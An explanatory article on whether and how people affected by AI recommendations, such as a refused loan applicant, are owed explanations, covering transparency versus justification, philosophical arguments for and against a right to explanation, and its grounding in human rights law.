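# Explaining AI recommendations to the people they affect, as a condition for respecting human rights

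## What it means for an AI system to explain a recommendation

An AI recommendation is any output of an AI system that a person or an institution may act on, such as a credit score, a ranking of job applicants, a piece of medical advice or a selection of news. Explaining a recommendation means saying why the system produced that output in that case. Banks, employers, hospitals, public authorities and online platforms use such systems, and most of the people affected have no technical training. Lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether those people have a right to an explanation and what would count as one.

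Official definitions of AI list recommendations as one of several kinds of output. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) adopts the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which says that an AI system infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". In practice these categories overlap. For example, a prediction that a loan applicant has a one in five chance of defaulting becomes a decision if a clerk rejects every applicant whose risk is above one in ten.

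The content of an explanation depends largely on who acts on the system's output. Sometimes a system scores a person and an institution decides. For example, a bank's software scores a loan application, and the affected person (the person the recommendation is about or addressed to) may never see the score. The bank is the decision-maker, meaning that it uses the recommendation and answers for the result. A full explanation has to cover both how the system arrived at the score and what the bank did with it.

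Other systems advise a person directly. A patient describes her symptoms to a chatbot, which advises her to see a doctor within the week. She makes the decision herself, so an explanation is useful mainly for weighing the advice. If the stated reason is a family history of heart disease and she has none, she knows to discount the advice.

Other systems select what a person sees, such as those that rank a social media feed or a page of job advertisements. Their recommendations are unrequested and rarely look like recommendations. Someone who never saw a job advertisement has no refusal letter to query, so an explanation must first tell them that a system made a selection. The same software can have more than one of these roles. A hospital's risk score informs the doctor's decision about treatment, and it becomes advice to the patient when the doctor reads it out.

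### A refused loan

Ana asks a bank for a loan. The bank's system computes a score from three features, a feature being one item of information about a person that a model uses:

score = −1 + 0.05 × income in thousands of euros − 0.6 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at current address

The bank grants the loan if the score is 0 or more. Ana has an income of 30,000 euros, two missed payments and two years at her address. Her score is −1 + 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.2 = −0.5, so the bank refuses her. What should the bank tell her?

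The formula is a toy, but real ones can look similar. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, now publishes a score from 100 to 999 points based on twelve criteria. These include payment defaults and the age of the current address, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* The law firm PwC Legal reports that a person with no payment disruptions receives 264 points for that alone. SCHUFA calls the score the world's first completely transparent credit score.

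Transparency here means telling people that a system is in use, what it is for, what data it uses and how well it works. Ana's bank would be transparent if it told her, "We score applications by computer from income, missed payments and time at current address, and we publish how often the score is wrong." An explanation would cover her own case: "Your score was −0.5, below the 0 we require, and your two missed payments lowered it." A justification would defend the outcome or the use of the score: "Customers who have missed payments default more often, and the law allows us to take that into account."

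A bank can supply any one of these without the others. If it marked Ana down for her birthplace and told her so, the explanation would be accurate, but the decision would still be indefensible. It could also refuse her for good reasons and not tell her anything.

Legal texts do not always distinguish explanation from transparency. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on the Council's AI treaty, treats the capacity to explain outputs as one aspect of transparency, and suggests that transparency could take the form of a list of the factors a system considers. Such a list would be useful to Ana, but it would not explain why she was refused a loan, because it would be the same for every applicant, including those who were approved.

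The gap between explanation and justification is harder to close. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two often confused complaints about machine learning (software that derives its rules from data). One is that a model is inscrutable, which a sensible description of its rules can fix. The other is that it is nonintuitive, meaning that people may be able to read the rules but cannot see why they should be the rules. Ana's formula is readable, but it is not obvious why two more years at the same address should count for as much as 4,000 euros of income. A penalty for missed payments is easier to accept because it fits what most people already believe about borrowers, while the address term does not. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition, without noticing, to get from a description of a rule to a judgment of it. Intuition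 is a poor way to judge machine learning, which companies often value because it finds patterns that defy intuition. To learn why the rules are what they are, one has to ask how the developers built the model.

In Germany in 2026, some people complained that their credit rating had fallen under the new SCHUFA score although their finances had not changed, according to the federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2026). One of them, whose rating had dropped to "good", called the drop neither transparent nor justified. These complaints do not show how common such drops are. PwC Legal notes that old and new scores are not directly comparable, so the new method may account for part of the difference. Still, adding up points under the new score's twelve criteria does not let people work out whether a drop is justified.

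### One output or the whole system

"Explain the system" and "explain this output" are different requests. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, liken the first to explaining how to bake a cake: one lays out the rules with no particular cake in view. An explanation of a decision, on their definition, describes in terms a human can follow how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should let an observer judge how far a given input mattered, which means answering at least one of these questions:

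- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would a change in one factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently, or two different-looking cases come out the same?

Ana might ask which of her three features weighed most, whether she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, and why a colleague on the same salary got one. These are all fair questions with different answers, and someone has to compute and check each answer.

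Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) call an explanation of a single output "local" and an account of a model's behaviour across many inputs "global". *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) recommends local methods for people with a stake in a particular case, such as a loan approval, and global methods for developers and auditors. The difference matters little for Ana's formula, because anyone who has the formula and her data can work out her result in a minute. But when a model combines thousands of features, an applicant could read a correct account of its general behaviour and learn almost nothing about her own result.

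Ana's formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Many systems are not, and for those engineers turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the fact, often by varying the inputs and recording how the output moves. (Usage is loose here. Dhar and colleagues note that researchers often treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same thing.)

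A post-hoc explanation can come from a different system than the one it explains. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) allows for this in its definitions and gives the example of a smart coffee machine. A man tries several times to order a coffee, gives up, and later receives a notification about the problem from his smart home app. The app can be wrong about the coffee machine, just as a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, and the person who reads the explanation has no easy way to tell. An interpretable model carries less of this risk, since anyone can check a statement about Ana's score against the formula itself.

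### Three sources of opacity

An AI system is opaque when the reasons for its recommendations stay hidden. The cause can be secrecy, the reader's lack of training, or the system's complexity, and each calls for a different remedy.

Secrecy means that somebody knows how the system works but withholds that information, perhaps to protect a trade secret. SCHUFA is a current example. Its new score is open, but the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that the bureau also runs other models, some of them more complex, including a separate score for mortgages. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises the findings, and *Bericht* (ntv, 2026) calls these scores invisible. Disclosure is the obvious remedy, and the law can compel it. Since 20 November 2026, the bureau has had to reveal what influences its score most (Schaaf, 2026, *Schufa*). But the Council of Europe's commentary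 requires states to balance disclosure against trade secrets, privacy, national security and other interests.

Disclosure does little for a reader who lacks the training to use the information. Ana could have the formula and still not realise that she must enter her income in thousands, or that a score below zero means refusal. Plain wording and someone to ask would both help her.

Complexity is the hardest of the three to overcome, because it can defeat experts too. The Council of Europe acknowledges that even the people who design or deploy a system often cannot trace exactly how it reached an output. A company in that position could publish everything it has without helping anyone understand the output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues nevertheless argue that AI systems should generally be technically able to provide the kinds of explanation the law already asks of humans, about whether and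 how certain factors affected a decision, though these explanations may sometimes be burdensome to produce. For example, one can find out that a missed payment changed the outcome without tracing every step of the computation.

### Different explanations for different people

Leue and colleagues define an explanation as information that contributes to a particular recipient's understanding of some matter, in a context and for a goal. Three of the four earlier definitions they compare are stricter, requiring the information to make the matter understandable. The weaker wording seems right, since people usually come to understand things over several exchanges. But under it, a single sentence can count as an explanation and still be far from enough. How much is enough depends on who is asking and why.

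Different people need different explanations of the bank's refusal of Ana's application. An engineer at the bank wants to know whether the model works as it should, for example whether the 0.6 per missed payment reflects a real pattern in past loans or a fault in the records that counted some payments twice. She needs technical detail about the whole model. A regulator wants to know whether the score is lawful and treats groups of applicants fairly. Points for time at the current address may count against recent immigrants, for instance, and nobody could establish that from one application. Ana wants to know why the bank turned her down, whether it has her facts right and what she can do now.

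Dhar and colleagues sort these audiences by their technical knowledge and their knowledge of the field in which the system operates. Developers have a lot of technical knowledge but know little about the field, while doctors and bankers are the reverse. Auditors have a moderate amount of both kinds of knowledge, and patients and customers have little of either. That last rating needs qualifying, because Ana may know nothing about credit risk, but she knows more than the bank does about her own payments. If one of the two "missed" payments was the bank's mistake, she is probably the only person who will notice. She can't use that knowledge if the explanation leaves out the facts the bank relied on.

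An explanation's wording matters as much as its content. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) distinguishes the evidence behind an explanation from how it is communicated. A clinician may want to inspect how much each feature contributed to a diagnosis, whereas the patient needs an accessible account that does not alarm her. The paper cites studies in which explanations that did not suit their readers led people to rely on a system when they should not have, or to disregard it when they should have relied on it, even though the evidence was technically correct. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, adds that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need. Ana's formula, though short, may therefore not be an adequate explanation for her.

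### What states and companies owe

Ana needs an explanation, but that alone doesn't oblige anyone to give her one. Human rights are one possible source of such an obligation. Every person has these rights simply as a human being, whatever their race, sex, nationality, religion or other status. The United Nations' *What Are Human Rights?* lists life, liberty, freedom of opinion, work and education among them. International human rights law places obligations on governments, so the obligations of Ana's bank, a private company, are less clear.

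The usual reference point is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under these principles, a state must protect people against human rights abuse by others, including companies, by taking appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress it. Because this duty is a standard of conduct, a state is not automatically responsible for abuse by a private bank, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take those steps. If the state controls the bank, an abuse by the bank may amount to a violation by the state itself.

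A company has a responsibility to respect human rights, which means it should avoid infringing them and address any harm in which it is involved. The principles create no new obligations in international law, and they separate this responsibility from legal liability, which is still largely a matter for national law. The responsibility is weaker than the state's duty because courts will not necessarily enforce it, but broader because it applies to companies of every size and goes beyond compliance with national law. A bank could therefore obey every statute and still fail to meet it. In practice a company needs a policy commitment, a process for finding and dealing with its effects on human rights (known in the principles as due diligence), and a way to put right the harm it causes.

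Many banks buy their scores from other companies. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights applies the principles to this case and concludes that a business is responsible for the AI systems it uses even when a third party developed them, so Ana's bank could not answer her just by saying that its supplier produced the score.

Binding international law on AI is newer and has gaps. The Council of Europe's AI treaty had 21 signatures by September 2026, and the European Union became its first Party that May, according to the organisation's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The treaty covers public authorities and private actors who work on their behalf. The Working Group notes with some concern that each signatory may decide how far, if at all, the treaty's measures apply to other companies. What Ana could demand from a private bank under the treaty would therefore depend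 on where she lives.

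## Deciding whether an explanation is owed

Whatever the law requires where Ana lives, anyone who says she has a moral right to an explanation must show that her interest in it is important enough to justify burdening the bank. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes that case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), and several critics of the right also weigh people's interest in an explanation against the burden of providing it.

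### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from another philosopher, T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right limits what a person or an institution may do, because unlimited discretion would have unacceptable results. Such limits are a burden, so a proposed right has to pass three tests. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, it must do so better than the alternatives, and its cost must be tolerable, which means that nobody could reasonably reject it. Her argument goes roughly like this:

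1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that have power over them and that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Decision-makers can supply explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from the decision-makers in these institutions.

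Informed self-advocacy consists of the abilities to tell decision-makers what one's interests are and have some influence on the rules (representation), to plan one's conduct to meet those rules (agency), and to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected afterwards (accountability). Agency depends on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend three years earning a qualification if a clerk's error could cancel it and nobody would correct the mistake.

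Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, has none of these abilities. Police arrest him, nobody ever tells him the charge, and a year later the authorities have him killed. He cannot obey rules he does not know or dispute an accusation he has never heard. Vredenburgh's real-life example is a group of teachers in Washington, D.C., where only eight percent of eighth graders were performing at grade level in maths. In 2009 the city introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poor teachers, and used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain. A teacher in that position cannot tell what she should have done differently, or whether the model had her pupils' results right.

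The first premise covers only institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchical institution, some people make rules for others, often without knowing much about those others' interests. Vredenburgh counts private companies as non-voluntary if they distribute goods that people can hardly do without. Ana can choose between banks, but she can't avoid all of them if she needs credit to lead a normal life. This argument would not require a tennis club to explain its membership rules, even if they were confusing.

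One objection to the third premise is that evidence of wrongdoing would do just as well as an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a number of low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. No employer had explained its decision, so the evidence was apparently enough. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's place, without a lawyer for a father, would not have complained. Someone who learns that she scored "red" still doesn't know what the test was supposed to measure or why an employer would think it relevant, so she can't tell whether she has grounds for a complaint.

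### What Vredenburgh thinks people are owed

Vredenburgh thinks decision-makers owe people two kinds of rule-based explanation, normative and causal. A normative explanation gives the relevant rules and the main reasons for having them or for applying them in this case. People need this to comment on a proposed rule or to challenge a decision. A causal explanation describes what people would generally have to do to get the result they want, based on what is known about causes in the population at large. Ana would learn what tends to make borrowers repay their loans, and which of those things count in an applicant's favor under the bank's rules.

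Neither is an account of how the system arrived at Ana's −0.5. The normative kind is closer to a justification, as the previous section used that word, than to an explanation. Vredenburgh argues that an explanation must be both true and intelligible to be useful, but a simple one may leave out what matters and a detailed one may be usable only by experts. Tailoring each explanation to its reader would solve this, but decision-makers could reasonably refuse the burden. She therefore requires only a general description of the rules, along with free experts and advocates to help people use it. Caseworkers used to give this kind of help in welfare offices. When Indiana automated its welfare system, a state senator complained that people who received a "failure to cooperate" notice no longer had anyone to call to find out which form or signature was missing.

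Sometimes a description of the rules is all that people need. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments treated each person's yearly income as if they had earned it evenly through the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns 26,000 dollars in six months and claims benefits for the other six, when she earns nothing. The system assigns her an income of 1,000 dollars for every fortnight and calculates that she owes the government money. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debts were mistaken without knowing anything more about their own case.

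However, the mistake in Australia was in the rule, and a description of the rules would not reveal an error in Ana's own payment record. Vredenburgh partly allows for such cases, because she accepts that decision-makers owe more personalised explanations where credit matters more to people's prospects.

### Autonomy and deliberation

The philosopher Bram Vaassen argues from autonomy, a person's ability to shape their life through their own plans and deliberate actions. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), he defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. On the theory of causation he adopts, one thing explains another if changing the first, while leaving other causes alone, goes along with a change in the second or in its probability. So a person who lacks the explanation also lacks information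 about how to get a different result. Under Ana's formula, she would have got the loan with another 10,000 euros of income, one fewer missed payment, or five more years at her address. Without this information, she can't decide whether to look for a better-paid job or stay at her address.

Vaassen tests the argument on an imaginary system called GOV-1, which selects candidates for all government jobs better than any team of humans could. Applicants can ask for a second opinion from a different system, the government answers for mistakes, and the public trusts the results. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes to work for the government cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or go abroad on an exchange programme, and so cannot weigh this ambition against her other plans. The example shows that a system can undermine people's autonomy even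 if engineers and regulators make it accurate, fair and accountable.

Vaassen claims only that transparency is valuable as a means to autonomy, and he acknowledges its drawbacks. If GOV-1 favoured members of debating clubs and this became known, students would join just to improve their chances, and membership would no longer indicate much about their skills. Applicants who can afford an expensive university would benefit most from learning that it counts. An explanation also gives people less control when they can't change the deciding factor. Elanor Taylor, otherwise a critic of the right to explanation, points out in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) that it may be useful even then. Someone refused health insurance because of a pre-existing condition can look for a different insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

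Other philosophers start from deliberation, a person's ability to reach judgments and make plans for her own reasons. If a hospital tells a patient she needs surgery but not why, she can't change the diagnosis, but she still has to decide whether to agree to the operation or ask another doctor, and she has nothing on which to base that decision. In this respect, withholding the reasons is like lying to her. But nobody has a claim to all the information that might improve their decisions. A person has a claim to information only if it matters to something central in her life and someone has it or ought to have it.

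By this argument, whether an explanation is owed doesn't depend on whether a machine was involved. Drivers who let navigation software choose their route don't feel wronged, but a doctor who phones a patient, announces a heart operation and hangs up has treated her badly, even if no software was used. No decision is purely automatic, either. People chose the training data, set the thresholds and decided to rely on the system, and they owe reasons to the patient it affects.

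### Trust, consent and public power

In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022), Kim and Routledge base the right to an explanation on consent. They describe consent as a transaction in which one party allows another to do something to them, under a certain explanation of what it will be. Online services give that explanation in their terms of service. But a company that uses machine learning often cannot say beforehand which data the system will end up using or what it will infer from them, so the consent is incomplete. The company is therefore also asking for trust, much as someone does when making a promise. People need evidence that the company will honour that trust, and Kim and Routledge argue that its readiness to explain itself afterwards is fitting evidence.

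Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. The first, to a remedial explanation, belongs to people whom the system has harmed or wronged. In 2019 David Hansson and his wife Jamie both applied for the Apple Card, a credit card run with the bank Goldman Sachs. His credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs stated that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. She could not learn from either response what had happened or who should correct it. Kim and Routledge add that a genuine apology, which they consider part of any remedy, includes an explanation.

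The second right is to an updating explanation, and people have it even if nothing has gone wrong. The paper compares it to a patient's right to withdraw tissue from research when a surgeon removed it for other reasons. Trust should change with the evidence, so people need to learn from time to time how a company has used their data in order to decide whether to keep allowing it. The updating right also supports the remedial one, since people may not discover a harm until they get some explanation of how the system treated them.

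The argument's reliance on consent is also its main limitation. Kim and Routledge accept that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis when a decision-maker does not need consent. If a city may evaluate its teachers without their consent, the argument would give the Washington teachers little support.

Seth Lazar's argument from legitimate authority fits their case better. Taylor summarises it, as does Stefan Buijsman in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026). Lazar holds that automated systems create and intensify power over people, and that those who authorise this power must be able to tell whether its holders use it legitimately and with proper authority. They need explanations to do so, even if the system produces the best possible outcomes. On this view, the public may be owed an explanation even when no affected individual has asked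 for one. Buijsman points out that transparency about the whole system, including how well human oversight works, would meet much of this need. But it would not help a teacher who wants to challenge her own dismissal, so the other arguments are still needed.

### Can the systems supply explanations?

Taylor accepts that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people have a right to them. She argues that to serve the purposes its supporters have in mind, an explanation must identify something that made a difference to the decision, in enough detail for the person's purpose. Suppose a lender turns down a mortgage applicant because she has no long-term loan history. From this reason, the applicant learns what to work on but not whether the decision was fair, because loan history might be a sign of responsible borrowing or just of being well off. To judge fairness, she also needs to know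 why the lender counts loan history.

Taylor raises three difficulties. With complex systems, it may be impossible to find out reliably what made the difference. It may also make no sense to ask a machine for its reasons, just as it makes no sense to blame a tree for dropping a branch on a car. And if people did have a right to explanations of this depth, banks, hospitals, governments and online platforms would face far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever did.

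On the first point, Vaassen replies that post-hoc methods can identify what made the difference to a decision without examining the system's internal workings. He concedes that these methods can mistake a correlation for a cause, and says researchers must check their reliability case by case. A 2024 post on Cardiff University's blog, *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation*, also argues that complexity does not automatically rule out a meaningful explanation. So the objection may hold for only some systems. Even then, it does not clearly excuse the decision-maker, who could have chosen a different system. Vredenburgh holds that when a process distributes serious harms, or things people are entitled to, the right to an explanation prohibits systems so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to meet the rules.

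The reply to the second difficulty is that the reasons belong to people. A lender chose to use loan history, or chose a model that uses it, and can say why it considers this appropriate. Taylor agrees that a system may reflect the reasons of the company behind it, but observes that companies usually hide those reasons too. That is true, but it shows only that companies do not volunteer their reasons, which is why some people want a right to them.

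Vredenburgh points to existing duties as evidence that the change would not be too great a burden. For example, the UK government advises employers to have clear rules of conduct and record their reasons for disciplining staff, and US lenders must give the principal reasons when they refuse credit. But these duties are modest, so they support a right to a short statement of reasons better than a right to the deeper explanations Taylor has in mind.

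Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes. On this view, consistently favouring the rich is reason enough to act against a system, however it works internally. This approach could detect harms that show up in statistics, such as Ana's bank refusing too many recent immigrants, but not a mistake the bank made about one of Ana's payments. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well the approach would protect individual autonomy.

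### Is accuracy enough?

Buijsman discusses several opponents of an explainability requirement who think a system only needs to be right often enough. Alex London argues that doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can leave diseases undiagnosed. Maya Krishnan argues that explanations are not needed to prevent discrimination, because people can detect bias in the pattern of a system's outputs and correct it.

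Buijsman replies that an AI system's accuracy is not the accuracy of the final decision, because in high-stakes settings the system rarely decides alone. In one experiment he cites, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people who had no advice, largely because they stuck to their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those helped by a system with 85% accuracy did worse and put in less effort than those whose system had 75% accuracy.

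These experiments undermine the assumption that a more accurate system means better decisions. They do not show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual kinds of AI explanation have brought little or no improvement in tests, although a few designed for a particular task have done better. His second argument seems stronger. Institutions improve their decisions over time partly because people challenge bad ones, and someone who agrees with the bank about the facts but disputes its reasoning has to know what that reasoning was. He also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these problems, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it, which would leave only arguments such as Vredenburgh's and Vaassen's.

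Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, dispute Vredenburgh's argument. They say that an explanation must be reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it independently) to serve self-advocacy. In some decisions, though, the decision-maker doesn't know the criteria in advance and has to discover them. An editor looking for first novels, for example, may realise what she values in a manuscript only when she reads it. If she had to defend every rejection by criteria that the author could verify, she might fall back on criteria such as length and genre, and choose worse books. Cordasco and Véliz find the same conflict between explanation and accuracy in AI systems. They conclude that an interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right to detailed explanations, because requiring them would systematically make decisions worse.

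It is unclear which decisions this objection covers. Lending looks unlike publishing because a bank knows from the start that it wants to predict repayment, but its model may find signs of repayment that nobody had thought of. The accuracy lost by using an explainable model also varies from case to case. Vredenburgh's answer is to let the complex model decide and use simpler rules to explain its decisions. But the explanation is unreliable if those rules misdescribe the model. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, note that critics dismiss such explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations, and Vredenburgh herself recognises that they could give people an illusion of understanding. So Cordasco and Véliz have identified a weakness in her position. They still think people are sometimes owed a detailed explanation, but for other reasons, namely legality, fairness and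 trust.

Buijsman suggests avoiding the conflict by giving AI a different role. A health insurer, for example, can let an opaque system approve claims that score highly and send the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI advice. The system never rejects a claim, so a person can explain every rejection. In another of his examples, a hospital system suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, and doctors make the diagnosis from the results. Both designs still require substantial human work, so they offer less to an institution that adopted AI to avoid it.

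### Is a right the best way to get there?

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg conclude in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that in most cases there is no such right. They consider several versions of it, including a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. In their view, the most plausible versions are each superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to achieve what their supporters want. They accept that an explanation is occasionally the only way to expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

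Other measures can serve some of the same purposes as explanations. An independent audit may be better than thousands of individual explanations at finding a biased model, and a second assessment by a human may correct an error that no one has diagnosed. The argument from rarity is less convincing. Nobody can tell in advance which refusals are unjustified, so a rule that gave explanations only to those who needed them would be hard to apply. Behm's case also suggests that people may fail to complain because they lack an explanation, which would make unjustified refusals seem rarer than they are. How common they are is an empirical question.

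Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. This objection largely doesn't apply to Vredenburgh, because the right she defends covers any institution whose fairness and legitimacy depend on self-advocacy, including a bureaucracy that uses only paper.

### A stricter standard for machines than for people

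The same suspicion of unequal treatment is behind the debate about whether AI is held to a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), whose argument Vaassen summarises, point out that human decision-makers are opaque too. When a hiring committee tells rejected candidates that their references were unconvincing or that they lacked experience, they usually accept that as an explanation, though nobody has examined the committee members' brains. Demanding full access to the inner workings of an AI system would hold it to a standard that no judge or committee could meet. A fair standard would require explanations at the same general level as the committee's.

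Vaassen agrees that people rarely need to know a system's inner workings, but he argues that they do need to know which changes in the input reliably change the result. This applies whether a machine or a committee decides, so his argument involves no double standard. He also doubts that the reasons people give are always the right model for an explanation. A committee with an unconscious bias may consistently mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names while sincerely citing their references as the reason. The pattern in its decisions would then be more informative than its stated reasons.

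Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a stricter standard for machines than for people. Vredenburgh thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because she believes explanations of algorithms are easier to produce. That may be true of Ana's formula, but for a complex model it depends on whether easy-to-produce explanations are accurate.

Comparing software with human decision-makers can also support higher standards for both. Even if a loan officer would have refused Ana without giving a reason, that does not justify the software in doing the same, because she may have had a legitimate complaint against the officer too. London's comparison with medicine has a similar limit. A doctor who does not know how a drug works can still tell the patient what it does and how often it fails, and the patient can decline the drug, whereas Ana cannot decline the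 refusal of her loan.

### What a decision-maker should ask

A bank or public authority can act without settling these disputes. It can ask how serious the effect on the person is, whether they can avoid it, and what they would do with an explanation.

The most familiar test is how serious the decision is. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024), in *Algorithmic decision-making*, report that people often say high-stakes decisions create a right to explanation and others do not. Vredenburgh also considers what the institution is distributing. She asks more of a process that imposes harms or decides entitlements than of one that hands out benefits, and she regards a single employer's decision about a job application as less serious than a credit decision. Behm's experience suggests some caution here. A rejection from one shop does little damage, but if most shops in town use the same test, the same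 person may fail everywhere. An employer should therefore consider who else uses the software before deciding that little is at stake.

The need for an explanation also depends on how easily people can avoid a system's recommendations. Someone who dislikes a music app's suggestions can skip them. If lenders use different credit models, an applicant who does badly on one may do well on another, and Vredenburgh thinks each lender then has less need to personalise its explanations. If the lenders all buy their scores from the same bureau, applying to another bank makes little difference.

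The third question determines what the explanation should contain. If Ana wants to qualify next year, she needs to know which changes would make a difference. To dispute this year's refusal, she needs to know which facts the bank relied on and why it considered them relevant. A patient deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice needs to know the reasons for it, and a user deciding whether to withdraw consent needs to know how the company has used her data. Sometimes a person can do nothing with an explanation because the institution has no procedure for hearing them. Vredenburgh notes that someone denied state benefits cannot use an explanation of the denial to overturn it if there is no appeals process. In that case, the authority should create one.

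## Identifying the human rights at stake

None of the main human rights treaties gives people an express right to have an automated decision explained. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a UN treaty that most states have joined, and the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) require reasons only in particular situations, such as when police arrest someone. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the EU's founding treaties, requires the EU's own institutions to give reasons for their administrative decisions, but this duty does not cover banks or national tax offices.

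Convention 108+ (2018), the Council of Europe's revised data protection treaty, entitles people to learn, on request, the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them. In December 2023, it had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed to enter into force, according to *From digital rights to international human rights*, by the international lawyer Yuval Shany.

Lawyers therefore usually derive the claim to an explanation from rights that the treaties do contain. The derivation goes roughly like this:

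1. A treaty guarantees a right, such as the right to a remedy.
2. In some situations, people cannot use that right unless they know why a system produced its output.
3. States must make treaty rights usable in practice.
4. In those situations, states must therefore make sure that people can find out why.

The European Court of Human Rights has long supported the third step. In *Airey v. Ireland* (1979), a woman was legally free to ask a court for a separation from her husband but could not afford a lawyer. The Court found a violation because the Convention is meant to guarantee practical and effective rights.

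The derivation depends mostly on its second step, which also limits its conclusion. Someone defending herself in court needs different information from someone choosing a news feed, so the explanation people are entitled to varies with the right at stake. Where people can exercise a right equally well without an explanation, the derivation does not entitle them to one.

Shany lists a right to explanation among the digital rights that may become separate human rights. To become one, it would have to belong to every human being, be impossible to lose, and be owed by states. In his account, new human rights also tend to need a moral case, an analysis of costs and benefits, and broad political support. A right to explanation has some support outside Europe, since China's 2021 data protection law includes a right to demand an explanation. But Shany argues at length only for the related right to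 a human decision-maker, which he finds harder to connect to existing human rights. A right to explanation may not need to become a separate human right if courts can derive most of it from older rights.

| Right | International Covenant | European Convention | EU Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective remedy | Article 2(3) | Article 13 | Article 47 |
| Fair hearing | Article 14 | Article 6 | Article 47 |
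| Private life | Article 17 | Article 8 | Articles 7 and 8 |
| Non-discrimination | Articles 2 and 26 | Article 14 | Article 21 |
| Freedom of thought | Article 18 | Article 9 | Article 10 |
| Freedom of expression and information | Article 19 | Article 10 | Article 11 |

### Effective remedy

When a state violates someone's rights, it must offer a way to complain and have the violation remedied. An unexplained AI recommendation can stop someone from even starting to use this right. A traveller whom border police keep pulling aside on a system's recommendation cannot tell whether she has grounds for a complaint if she doesn't know why the system flagged her.

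The leading European case is about air passengers. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines pass their booking records to national police units. These records can include requests for special meals or medical assistance, as *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (2023) notes. The units compare the records with police databases and preset criteria to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In July 2017, a Belgian human rights association, the Ligue des droits humains, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law on passenger data. That court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*.

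In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the association's main argument and upheld the directive, but greatly narrowed how states may apply it. The court held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had matched a passenger, which would deprive the passenger of an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* sets out both passages.

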